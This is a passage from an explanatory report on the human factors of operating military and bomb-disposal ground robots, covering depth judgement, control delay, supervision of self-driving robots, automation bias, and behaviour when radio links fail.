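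Shadows can also hinder operators. David Drascic's 1991 research on bomb-disposal operators, summarised by Chen and colleagues, found that experts had particular trouble with small objects outdoors and in bright sunshine and shadow. Bright light gives the gripper a sharp shadow, but it can also make a small object hard to see among other shadows.

Stereo displays, which give each eye the picture from a different camera, are the obvious remedy here, as they are for driving. The evidence from handling objects is mixed:

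- Drascic found that the benefit lasted in tasks that really depended on two-eyed depth perception. In other tasks it faded as people learned to use the clues in a flat picture.
- In another 1991 experiment, Draper, Handel and Hood had people tap targets with a remote arm. Stereo helped only with the harder tasks, and only inexperienced participants.
- Cole, Merritt and colleagues (1990), in *Remote-manipulator tasks impossible without stereo TV*, had operators guide a rod through a maze of twisted wire, designed to leave few other clues to depth. Early performance was far better with stereo.
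- Green and colleagues found no significant benefit for operators of a ship's crane in 2003.

These results are reasonably consistent. Stereo helps most when the flat picture lacks information the operator needs and the operator hasn't yet learned to work without it. A technician who practises on the same training object every week may soon gain little from stereo. On a real call, the object is often unfamiliar and partly hidden among other things, which is closer to the wire maze, so the experiments in which the benefit faded may understate how much stereo would help in the field.

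Stereo cameras also have to be the right distance apart. According to Chen and colleagues, Louis Rosenberg found in 1993 that people matched depths best with the cameras 2 to 3 centimetres apart, less than half the distance between human eyes. Operators generally prefer stereo to flat displays, but some studies found that stereo did not improve their work, so their preference alone is a weak reason to buy stereo displays.

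*STEREO VISION FOR EXPLOSIVE THREAT DEFEAT* (Chenault, Pezzaniti and colleagues, 2010) describes a stereo kit for the TALON robot, with one pair of cameras on the mast and another at the gripper. Yet in August 2025, US Air Force technicians were still judging depth from flat video by watching shadows or attaching zip ties to their grippers, according to Broughton's *From Capstone to Combat Readiness*.

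Daniel Trombone, then an Air Force master sergeant, asked his unit which problems he could solve in a two-month university project, and one answer was the difficulty of judging depth. His device uses infrared sensors and LED lights to put a fixed visual reference in the camera's view. Trombone told the US military's media service, DVIDS, that stereo cameras cost more, are easier to jam and are harder to repair in the field. Broughton says the first prototype helped operators judge distance but gives no measurements, so it is hard to tell how the device would compare with stereo cameras.

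Another solution is to measure the distance and display it on the video, so the operator does not have to judge it by eye. NREC's *3D Visualization for EOD Robots* describes a module from Carnegie Mellon University that replaces the gripper camera and adds a continuously updated range to the video. But a range to the middle of the object does not help if the gripper is about to hit a strap sticking out from the object's side.

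### Delay and small targets

Fitts's law says that the time a person needs to reach a target increases with its distance and decreases with its width. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, used it to study delay. Their experiment was a pointing task on a screen, with no robot. Eight people used a mouse to move a cursor onto targets between 2 and 17 millimetres wide, with one of four delays between the hand's movement and the cursor's:

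| Delay | Average movement time | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.3 ms | 911 ms | 3.6% |
| 25 ms | 934 ms | 3.6% |
| 75 ms | 1,059 ms | 4.9% |
| 225 ms | 1,493 ms | 11.3% |

From the shortest delay to the longest, movement times rose by 64 percent and errors by 214 percent. The extra time, 582 milliseconds, was more than two and a half times the extra delay. MacKenzie and Ware suggest that people reach a target through a series of smaller movements, each of which brings them closer, and that the delay slows every one of them. Their formula for the time in milliseconds is approximately:

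time = 230 + (169 + delay) × difficulty

difficulty = log₂(distance / width + 1)

A handle 3 centimetres wide and 45 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂(16) = 4, so a delay of 200 milliseconds adds 800 milliseconds to the movement. A box 15 centimetres wide at the same distance has a difficulty of 2, so the same delay adds 400 milliseconds. The constants come from people using a mouse, so nobody should use them to predict how long a robot's arm will take. The pattern of delay adding more time to more difficult movements is more likely to carry over, because an operator also brings a gripper to its target through a series of corrections.

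Delay also worsened performance in experiments on tasks closer to a gripper's work. Chen and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Lane and colleagues in which inserting and extracting objects took significantly longer once the delay exceeded 500 milliseconds. In a 1998 study by Watson and colleagues, people grasped and placed objects less well when the delay varied a lot (a standard deviation above 82 milliseconds). Placing was affected more than grasping because people had to look at the result more often.

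A technician can deal with delay more easily than a driver can, by moving slowly. During a delay of 200 milliseconds, a gripper travels 1 centimetre at 5 centimetres a second, but only 2 millimetres at 1 centimetre a second. The technician can also usually hold the arm still after each small movement until the picture catches up. Stopping this often is more of a problem on a supply route, where a vehicle may sink into mud.

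### Weight, texture and resistance

A person picking up a bag by hand learns its weight, how firm it is and whether it is caught on something, mostly without thinking. Someone doing the same through a robot loses nearly all of this information. Pomranky and colleagues note that the military robots of the time typically gave their operators no sound or touch feedback.

Some newer robots give the operator a limited sense of touch. The T7 does this with controlled vibrations, according to Fletcher, and Pathfinder International describes British Army robots with haptic feedback (feedback through touch) for operators using a handgrip. Neither source gives measurements of how much this improves the work. The operator can tell from a vibration that the gripper has touched something. Full force feedback provides more information, because the handle pushes back harder as the arm meets more resistance.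 Over a delayed link, though, the operator feels the push only after the arm has already pressed harder, and reacts later still.

Pressing gently is difficult for an operator who cannot feel the contact, because a small error in position can produce a large force. If the arm and the object together give way by 1 millimetre for every 10 newtons, overshooting by 5 millimetres produces a force of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram load. The operator would have trouble seeing an overshoot that small on a screen.

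Another approach is to let the robot control the pressure. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 people in Bristol used a robot arm in Genoa to wipe a flat surface, as workers do to check for contamination in nuclear plants. With a touchscreen, they drew the path with a finger while the robot regulated how hard it pressed. They finished in a median of 2.5 minutes, compared with 5.4 with a joystick, and reported a lower workload. The experiment compared ways of steering the arm, so it doesn't show how much the automatic pressure control helped. A flat, known surface is also far easier to press on evenly than a soft bag on rough ground.

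Operators have to judge the rest by sight. They can estimate **weight** by lifting an object slightly and watching whether the robot's body leans. A load held far in front can tip the robot over. Suppose a 73-kilogram robot has its centre of gravity 30 centimetres behind the front of its tracks. If we ignore the arm's weight, the robot can lift about 27 kilograms at 80 centimetres in front of the tracks, and about 55 kilograms at 40 centimetres. An operator who is unsure of the weight should therefore bring the robot closer before lifting.

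Texture is harder to judge. In a well-lit close-up, the operator can tell cloth from metal, but wet and dry plastic may look the same until one slides out of the jaws. Practising with similar materials helps the operator guess how an object will behave.

Operators can detect resistance by comparing the movement they command with what moves. If an operator pulls and the robot's body creeps forward while the object stays still, something is holding the object, and pulling harder could release it suddenly.

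## Watching a robot that drives itself, and correcting it

A technician who commands a robot's arm knows what it should do next, but a soldier watching a self-driving robot did not choose most of its movements. If the robot swerves left, the soldier may have only a few seconds to work out whether it is avoiding a crater or making a mistake.

### From noticing to handing back

Suppose a supply robot following a scanned track starts to drift towards a ditch on its left. An intervention has six steps:

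1. Notice the deviation. The robot's position moves off the planned line on the map, or the edge of the track gets closer in the picture.
2. Work out the cause. The robot may be driving round something, its tracks may be slipping, or its software may have the wrong position.
3. Choose the smallest correction that deals with that cause. Moving a waypoint won't help a robot that has the wrong position, because it will miss the new waypoint by the same distance.
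4. Act, preferably with a single command. Several commands in quick succession make it hard to tell which one the robot is following.
5. Confirm that the robot has received the command and is doing what the operator meant. It may take an unexpected path to the new waypoint.
6. Hand control back after a takeover, once the cause has gone.

Handing control back to the robot needs as much care as taking it over. The software may still hold the old plan, so the robot could turn round to reach a waypoint the operator has already driven past. Before handing back, the operator should check the robot's position, delete any waypoints behind it and look at its current planned path. The first few metres after the handover are also worth watching.

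This order works only when there is time to think. If the robot is already two metres from the ditch, the operator should stop it before looking for the cause.

### The smallest sufficient correction

The table ranks the corrections by how much of the driving they take away from the software:

| Correction | When it is enough | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjust a waypoint or the speed | The robot is driving well, but to the wrong place or too fast | The new route may cross ground that no one has checked |
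| Pause | The operator doesn't yet understand what is happening | The robot stands in the open, or sinks into mud |
| Veto a manoeuvre | One proposed move is bad, but the rest of the plan is sound | The operator may see the proposal too late |
| Take over completely | The software can't handle the ground, or its sensors or position are wrong | The link may be too weak for steering, or the operator may not be ready |

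Small corrections leave the operator free to watch for drones and mines, and they depend less on the link than steering does. But a series of them can take more attention than steering. An operator who has moved three waypoints in the last hundred metres would probably do better to drive until the ground improves.

Takeovers go best when the operator plans them. The operator of the Lava regiment's robot took over in front of dense vegetation, which a crew can usually spot in advance on a map or from a drone. An operator who knows a takeover is 200 metres away can stop watching the sky, check the link and study the ground before touching the controls.

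### A time budget for fifteen metres

Unplanned takeovers are much harder. For example, a robot might be moving at 2 metres a second, slightly slower than Hornet's Tarhan, when a hazard its software can't recognise appears 15 metres ahead. An operator who has been watching something else needs time to work out where the robot is, what it is doing and what is in front of it.

| | Context regained in 3 s | Context regained in 6 s |
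| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing (2 s) | 4 m | 4 m |
| Regaining the context | 6 m | 12 m |
| Delays in the link and controls (0.4 s) | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| Braking | 1 m | 1 m |
| Total | 11.8 m | 17.8 m |

The robot stops 3.2 metres short of the hazard in the first case and hits it in the second. The operator has at most 4.6 seconds to regain the context.

Reacting sooner or driving more slowly would help more than a faster link. An operator who presses stop on noticing the hazard, without working anything out first, stops the robot after 5.8 metres. At half the speed, even the slower operator needs less than 9 metres to stop it.

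Chen and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Squire and colleagues in which people directed simulated robots in a team game. Switching between tasks slowed their responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. Other research suggests that the delay is shorter when people get a cue and have time to prepare, which is another reason to plan takeovers.

The operator needs the same 5.4 seconds in the first case and 8.4 in the second to notice, understand and veto a detour that the robot proposes with a countdown. If the countdown is shorter, the operator effectively has no veto. At 2 metres a second, the robot would have to propose the detour 11 to 17 metres in advance, or wait.

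Requiring approval avoids this problem, because the robot does nothing until the operator agrees. In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, most airline pilots preferred approval in normal conditions and a veto when they were busy or short of time. Olson and Sarter's later simulator experiment suggests that approval isn't a reliable safeguard under time pressure either. The pilots often missed conflicts before agreeing, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

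Experiments with drones don't settle whether operators should have to approve a machine's actions or only be able to veto them. A 2002 study by Ruff and colleagues found that approval gave the best mission efficiency, although operators' workload rose because they double-checked an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. In a 2006 study by Cummings and Mitchell, people controlling four drones did worst with approval when they had to change plans often. With a veto, they were most aware of the current situation but wrongly destroyed more targets.

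Whether a ground robot acts unless vetoed or waits for approval should depend on what happens if the operator is looking elsewhere. A veto suits a small detour on open ground, where an unnoticed mistake does little harm. The robot should wait for approval before entering an unscanned field.

### Why people miss things on a screen

Even professionals find vigilance, or staying alert for something that rarely happens, difficult. Chen and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Muthard and Wickens in which pilots detected only about 30 percent of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plans. In a 2001 study by Mumaw and colleagues, pilots noticed 1 of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated aid. These figures may be too pessimistic for driving, because a robot leaving the road is easier to see than a changed label in a cockpit. They are more relevant to whether an operator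 will notice that a robot has switched from self-driving to manual control.

In a 2006 study by Chadwick, people supervised one, two or four semi-autonomous ground robots and had to catch contextual errors, in which a robot works correctly but does the wrong thing in the circumstances, such as following a poor route perfectly. The robot can't raise an alarm because it has no fault to detect. The limits on participants' attention were most apparent in this task. A robot would make the same kind of error if it drove smoothly along a scanned track towards a bridge that had been shelled that morning.

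People can also miss a change when something else attracts their attention, which psychologists call change blindness. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 2009 with people who monitored video from a drone and a ground robot. Target icons on their map sometimes moved unexpectedly. Participants missed most of these changes, particularly when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. A flashing warning about one problem can therefore distract operators from another.

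Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, note that operators can become complacent when automation has worked properly for a long time before its first failure. Better software will make these failure-free periods longer. Work from 1993 cited by Chen and colleagues found that people became complacent when they had several tasks at once, but not when monitoring was their only task.

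This is a problem for Kopach's idea of turning the driver into a dispatcher, because someone who is also looking for drones and mines is more likely to stop checking the automation properly. A crew can reduce the conflict by having one soldier watch the sky and another watch the robot, but it then saves less labour than it hoped.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without properly weighing other available information. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied it with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system normally ran by itself, but valves stuck or leaked and sensors failed. Participants had to identify each fault, order the right repair, and manually control the affected part of the system during the one-minute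 repair. Meanwhile, they recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked an icon whenever it appeared.

After several hours of training, the researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group always worked without help. The second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and the third had one that also listed the necessary actions. The fourth group's aid also carried out the actions once the student approved them. The researchers told the aided groups that the diagnoses were highly reliable but not perfect, and to check each one before ordering a repair.

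In the main experiment, the aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis: six in the second group, seven in the third and five in the fourth. Thirteen of the 14 people without an aid identified the fault correctly.

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. But they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the people who caught the error slowed down.

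In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked participants what they had seen. Eleven had followed the aid, and five of those had opened all the necessary readings. Four of the five couldn't correctly report what the readings showed. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. The researchers describe this as looking but not seeing.

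That is a problem for control units that make the operator tick off a list of checks. A log may show that the operator opened the camera view before approving a route, but not that the operator noticed a ditch in it.

Operators might rely less on the software if they judged the scene before seeing its answer. Chen and colleagues report 2001 experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues on an aid for recognising targets. People who saw the aid's answer together with the scene relied on it too much. Those who had to decide first tended to stick to their own answers even when the aid's were better. Judging first could therefore lead operators to rely on the software too little. It would also be too slow for steering, though it might work for choosing a route.

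Having seen an aid fail also helps people catch its mistakes. In the second experiment by Manzey's group, 9 of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. But the earlier failure may need to be of the same kind as the later one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms during training. They were later less likely to overlook faults when the alarm stayed silent, but no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

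People can still do better with an aid that is sometimes wrong than with no aid. In the first experiment, the aided groups diagnosed almost every fault correctly while the aid was right, and about 98 percent of all 19 faults when its wrong diagnosis is included. The unaided group was right about 91 percent of the time in both cases. Whether the aid is worth having depends on how serious the consequences of each mistake are.

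The first experiment also tested manual skill by taking the aids away in the last block. The groups that had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen level more stable than they had at the start, but the group whose aid had acted for them did not improve. All three aided groups got faster at diagnosing faults, so only the skill participants had stopped practising suffered. The effect was small, but it appeared after two hours of using an aid. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years, so their experiment may underestimate them.

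### Letting the robot switch control

In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when software, as well as the operator, can decide when the operator takes over. Twenty people used a simulated robot to find a victim at a disaster site, taking it across a 24-by-24-metre arena and back. They could steer with a joypad or click a point on the map and let the robot drive itself there.

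For ten of the participants, only the operator could switch between self-driving and teleoperation. For the other ten, software could switch too, in either direction. This software compared the robot's speed with the speed that a planning program calculated it should make towards its goal. A large gap suggested that the operator or the self-driving software, whichever was driving, was having trouble. The researchers had tuned the switching software using data on when people switched in earlier experiments. An alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen announced every switch.

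In each run, the researchers impaired both the robot's self-driving and the operator's driving for 30 seconds, at different times. They added noise to the robot's laser scanner, and they gave the operator a puzzle that involved comparing rotated shapes. Operators had to give the puzzle priority over the robot. Each operator did five runs after about 20 to 25 minutes of training.

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, give the performance results of the same experiment. The table combines them with the participants' answers to a questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 5:

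| | Operator switches, run 1 | Operator switches, run 5 | Either switches, run 1 | Either switches, run 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to finish | 291 s | 280 s | 292 s | 282 s |
| Switches per run | 4.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Time in self-driving | 84% | 79% | 71% | 77% |
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.90 |
| Confidence in oneself | 4.15 | 4.70 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Mutual understanding | 4.25 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.80 |

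Both groups became about 10 seconds faster, and neither outperformed the other, so letting the software switch control had no measurable effect on the driving. By the fifth run, the software intervened less than once per run.

The three ratings rose significantly only in the group whose software could switch. This is weak evidence that sharing control builds trust, because the other group's ratings also rose, each group had only ten people, and the two groups' average ratings did not differ significantly. Trust in the robot was also close to the top of the scale from the start, and the questionnaire didn't separate trust in the robot's driving from trust in its choice of when to switch.

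In the group with shared switching, people who felt that they and the robot understood each other better switched less often and finished sooner. Understanding may improve performance, or a smooth run may make people feel they understand the robot. In the other group, participants who believed more strongly that their own actions determine what happens to them trusted the robot less.

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin suggest that the switching software freed people to concentrate on the puzzle. The group with shared switching answered an average of 8.5 puzzles correctly in the last run, up from 6.6 in a test before the runs. But participants had no robot to look after in that first test, so practice is a more likely explanation.

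Sharing control should be most valuable when the operator is overwhelmed or has lost contact with the robot. The experiment could not show much about this because the laser noise and the puzzle never overlapped, so either the person or the software was always able to drive. The participants also knew that both disturbances were coming. In Ukraine, vegetation might confuse the software while a drone has the operator's attention. If the software then switched to teleoperation, it would give the controls to someone who wasn't looking. A safer design would slow or stop the robot until the operator confirmed the takeover.

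All the collisions happened during teleoperation, although participants let the robot drive itself more than 70 percent of the time. That supports keeping the robot in self-driving when it is working well. But one of the researchers, an experienced operator, finished in about 272 seconds with no collisions while using self-driving only about 60 percent of the time. One person's single run in each condition is weak evidence, but this operator may have been better at recognising when steering by hand was worthwhile. The participants were still improving after an hour and a quarter.

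### Showing the plan and the reasons

An operator could regain the context faster if the control unit showed what the robot was trying to do. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe a US Army Research Laboratory model with three levels of such information, which researchers call transparency. For a robot driving round a fallen tree, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What it covers | Possible message |
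| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Current actions and plans | "Leaving track to the left, rejoining in 20 m" |
| 2 | Reasons | "Tree across track, ground firmer on left" |
| 3 | Predicted outcome, often with its uncertainty | "Detour takes 40 s, small chance of getting stuck" |

The laboratory tested these levels in simulations of the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot meant to accompany infantry. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched the robot's icon move along a path and answered questions about what it was doing. One group saw only the robot's current status, a second also saw its reasons, and a third saw its predictions and uncertainty as well. The groups' situation awareness did not differ significantly. On one of the trust questionnaires, trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw reasons without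 predictions.

A later experiment, *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), had clearer results. It compared four displays, with 60 people monitoring the robot while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. With more transparent displays, participants understood the robot better and trusted it more, and their reported workload did not differ. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) had also found no difference in workload.

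The participants in these experiments watched the robot but did not have to rescue it. More trust is also an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. A better test is whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Barnes and colleagues describe such a test by Mercado and colleagues, in which participants chose between two plans for using unmanned vehicles to defend a base. The software's preferred plan was right in 63 percent of cases. When participants also saw reasons or predictions, they followed fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones. They took no longer to respond and reported no higher workload.

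But explanations can't make up for poor reliability. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes research in which participants who saw the robot make one error kept rating it as less reliable, even when it made no more errors. Greater transparency increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

### When more information gets in the way

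More information can also make an operator's work harder. Barnes and colleagues summarise experiments in which people supervised a simulated convoy while software suggested route changes. Short text explanations helped participants avoid relying on bad suggestions, but unnecessary information worsened their performance.

*Soldier–Robot Team Communication* (Barber, Abich and colleagues, 2018) describes another Army experiment, in which soldiers at Fort Benning looked for threats on a simulated patrol while a robot sent them visual reports. The longer soldiers took to respond to a report, the higher they rated their workload. Complicated reports may have burdened them, or they may have responded more slowly because they were already overloaded. How often they expected status updates depended on how hard their main task was, so a fixed rate of reporting is likely to be wrong for part of any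 mission. Three quarters of the soldiers quickly settled on either text or images, so the control unit should probably let them choose.

The time budget also limits how much an explanation can help. If reading a message takes two seconds, a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels another 4 metres in that time, which is more than the spare distance in the first example. Explanations are useful before a manoeuvre starts or after the robot has stopped. During an emergency, the operator needs only the picture, the robot's mode and the stop control.

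In 2007, Cummings and colleagues tested a timeline that warned people supervising four drones when several would need attention at once. Chen and colleagues report that showing a potential problem without offering a solution was no more effective than showing nothing. A warning that two robots will reach difficult ground together should therefore include a suggestion, such as holding one under cover for three minutes.

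### Alerts and interruptions

Alerts can reduce the need to watch constantly, but designers have to balance false alarms against missed hazards. Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects along a route, two of which are dangerous. If it flags both and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it is about 99 percent accurate, but about 10 of the operator's 12 alerts are false.

According to research that Chen and colleagues review, operators respond less to alerts when many are false. When a system misses many problems, they watch the automated task more closely and neglect their other work. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms hurt performance on the automated task more than misses did, and hurt performance on the other task at least as much as misses did. However, Lees and Lee found in 2007 that people trusted a system more, and followed its alerts more readily, when it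 warned of real conditions that happened to need no action. Showing the operator what set off an alert, such as a picture of the suspicious object, could therefore help the operator see whether it had a real cause.

It is better to reduce false alarms by grading the robot's response than by accepting many more missed mines. The robot could slow down and mark an uncertain object on the screen, and sound an alarm only when a collision is likely or the object looks like a mine. Slowing down also gives the operator more time to look.

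Interruptions do the most harm while someone is forming a plan or judging its result, according to research that Chen and colleagues cite. A low-battery alert that can wait should not appear in the middle of a takeover.

After an interruption, the operator has to find out what has changed. One aid from 2005, by St. John and colleagues, keeps a written history of events on the screen. For a ground robot, it might show that the robot left the track at 14:02 to avoid a crater, rejoined it a minute later, and then lost its picture for eight seconds. Reading these three lines is much quicker than replaying the video. But the list contains only what the software detected, so the operator still has to check the road for anything it missed.

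## Losing the link or the robot

An operator can correct a self-driving robot only while commands reach it. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, considers the vehicles fairly simple and says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* that "the most important and most difficult issue is communication." A robot that loses its control channel effectively drops out of the mission.

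### How a link fails

Radio signals weaken with distance. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. Close to the ground, it can cut the power to about a sixteenth, because the signal reflected off the ground partly cancels the direct one. The curve of the Earth also limits range. On flat, bare ground, the distance to an antenna's horizon in kilometres is roughly 3.6 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. A robot with its antenna half a metre up therefore drops below the horizon of an antenna 2 metres up after less than 8 kilometres, and a ridge or treeline can block the signal much sooner.

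Interference from other transmitters, including friendly ones, can accidentally drown out the signal. Jamming is interference that an enemy causes on purpose. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes ground robots as harder to jam than aerial drones, but terrain can block their signal more easily because their antennas are low.

| Cause | How it usually develops | What the operator is likely to see |
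| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Gradually | A coarser picture, then longer and longer freezes |
| Terrain | Suddenly, and at the same place on every run | A freeze as the robot passes behind a bank or enters trees |
| Interference | On and off | Uneven delay and short freezes, wherever the robot is |
| Jamming | Often suddenly, and it may last | Several channels failing at once, or commands that get no answer |

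Uneven delay is often the first sign that the link is failing. Many radios resend data that didn't get through, so pictures start to arrive in bursts before they stop altogether. An operator who recognises the stutter may have a few seconds to stop the robot somewhere sensible. At its speed of eight kilometres an hour, Hornet travels 11 metres in five seconds.

The video usually fails before the commands do because it needs far more of the link's capacity, so it is worth pressing stop even when the screen has frozen. Noise near the robot may also block incoming commands while the outgoing video stays clear. This is more dangerous because the operator sees nothing wrong until they try to turn the robot.

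### Telling a broken link from a broken robot

A robot that ignores a turn command may have a jammed track, or it may never have received the command. The best evidence is whatever still arrives from the robot:

- If fresh readings show the motors straining and the position doesn't change, the link is fine and the robot is stuck.
- If the camera turns on command and the tracks don't, the fault is probably in the tracks or their motors.
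- If the picture is live but the robot acknowledges nothing, commands aren't getting through.
- If nothing arrives at all, the cause could be the link, a dead battery or a mine.

When a robot goes silent, its last readings can help the crew tell whether they have lost the link or the robot. A signal that faded over a minute suggests a lost link. A strong signal and a half-full battery followed by sudden silence suggest that something hit the robot, although jamming can look the same. A second channel or a drone overhead may settle the question. If the crew guesses wrong, they may abandon a working robot or risk a second one to reach a wreck.

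Ground robots used to break down so often that an operator had good reason to suspect the robot first. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) reviewed ten studies of 15 robot models in search and rescue or military use, and reported 6 to 20 hours between failures. One study followed 13 robots for two years, and another recorded 35 failures in 32 days. The main cause varied between studies. Effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on things, accounted for 50 percent of failures in one, while the control system accounted for 54 percent in another. Short radio range and too little bandwidth for video were also common causes, so some of the recorded failures were in the link rather than the robot.

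*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) found that two thirds of the failures in two of the studies could be repaired in the field, though this helps only if someone can safely reach the robot. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reported a better average of 24 hours between failures for 15 robots, but the robots were fit for use only 54 percent of the time.

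Machines seem to have improved since then. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that one Ukrainian unit used a single TerMIT for 18 sorties in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move. That is about 4.9 hours per sortie. If failures strike at random, the chance of finishing a sortie without one is:

chance of no failure = e^(−hours driven / average hours between failures)

This gives a 44 percent chance of finishing a 4.9-hour sortie without a failure at the old review's lower figure, and 78 percent at its upper one. Even at the upper figure, the chance of 18 such sorties in a row without a failure is about 1 percent. But mechanics may well have repaired the TerMIT between trips, and soldiers are more likely to talk about a robot that lasted than one that didn't.

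### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9, a 12-ton ground robot with a 30-millimetre cannon, had trouble with its control link and its machinery in combat trials in Syria. The main evidence comes from Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, who presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, Anisimov reported that operators could control the robot from an average of only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The rollers and suspension springs were unreliable, and the cannon had six delays and one complete failure. Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots of this kind could not yet do their jobs in conventional fighting.

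The encyclopedia article *Uran 9* cites an unnamed industry source who disagreed, saying that the vehicle "demonstrated high performance" in Syria. Task & Purpose reported that Vladimir Dmitriev, head of the arms maker Kalashnikov, said in January 2019 that the Russian army had adopted the Uran-9. Adoption doesn't contradict Anisimov, because engineers could have fixed some of the faults by then, and armies sometimes adopt weapons that don't work well.

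Anisimov's account is more believable than the denial. It is specific, and a defence ministry researcher had little to gain by embarrassing a Russian weapon. But the press reports all go back to this one presentation, and without the number of hours driven, nobody can turn 19 losses of control into a failure rate. (A later report of a Uran-9 breaking down before it saw combat comes from UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs.)

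The short range may have been the worst problem. An operator 400 metres from an armed robot in a town is close enough to the fighting to get shot, which defeats much of the purpose of remote control. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, Russian designers were trying to make the Uran-9 more autonomous so that its operators could move further back.

### Stop, wait, retrace or continue

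Since links will fail, someone has to decide beforehand what the robot does when that happens. According to CFI Notebook, a site for pilots in training, small unmanned aircraft typically hover, return home or land. A ground robot can stop without the risk of falling, but getting home is often harder because it has to find a way between trees that an aircraft could fly over.

| Behaviour | When it is safest | Risk on a supply run | Risk with a wounded soldier aboard |
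| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | People or steep drops are close, or the robot has lost its position | A drone finds the robot in the open, or it sinks into mud | The soldier lies exposed where medics may not be able to go |
| Wait for a set time, then try something else | Gaps are usually short and there is cover | The load arrives late | Treatment starts late |
| Retrace its path | The signal was good a short way back | The load doesn't arrive, or the robot meets a mine laid since it passed | On the way home, the robot drives back towards the front |
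| Continue | The rest of the route is well mapped, and standing still is more dangerous | The load ends up in the wrong place, perhaps with the enemy | Nobody can correct an error that could kill the soldier |

A short wait is a good first response to a lost link. Standing still for one minute each time would have got the Uran-9 through 17 of the 19 breaks that Anisimov reported. After that, more waiting is less and less likely to help, because the cause is probably something that won't go away by itself, such as a hill.

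Retracing its path works quite well when a robot loses its link because of a hill. In the patent *Autonomous behaviors for a remote vehicle*, the robot saves time-stamped points as it drives, each at least a minimum time and distance from the last. When it loses the link, it drives back from point to point until it receives a control signal. The robot has to know its position to do this, which is a problem where satellite navigation is unreliable.

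Another patent, *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots*, describes a simpler method that stores the operator's most recent commands and reverses them. It is meant to spare the operator from walking somewhere dangerous to restore the link. The robot needs no map, but its errors add up, because tracks that slipped on the way in won't slip by the same amount on the way out. If the robot's heading is off by 2 degrees, it will be 1.7 metres off its old path after 50 metres. That may be acceptable for backing out from behind a building, but not for travelling several kilometres through a minefield.

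Casualty evacuation makes retracing more complicated. On the way out the robot is empty, and the crew can treat it like a supply robot. Once the wounded soldier is aboard, retracing the most recent points would take the robot back to where the soldier was hit. The crew therefore has to change the setting at the pickup so that "retrace" follows the outbound track home. They could easily forget this while loading a stretcher under fire, so the control unit should prompt them to do it.

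If a robot carrying supplies loses its link, a reasonable default would be to wait a minute, go back as far as the last good signal, and then stop in the nearest cover. If it is carrying a wounded soldier, stopping for good could be fatal. How long it should wait depends on the injury as well as the ground. A soldier with a broken leg may be better off under trees for an hour, but one who is bleeding heavily may not survive that long. The crew should therefore set the waiting time for each evacuation instead of relying on a fixed timer.

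### How many robots come back

Ukraine's monthly totals count only successful missions, so they can't be used to calculate a completion rate. Figures from individual units suggest very different loss rates. Robots on active parts of the front usually last three or four missions, which implies a 25 to 33 percent chance of destruction per mission. One company in the 92nd Assault Brigade lost two robots in 60 missions, a rate of about 3 percent. At that rate, about seven in ten robots would survive ten missions, compared with about one in 18 at a 25 percent loss rate.

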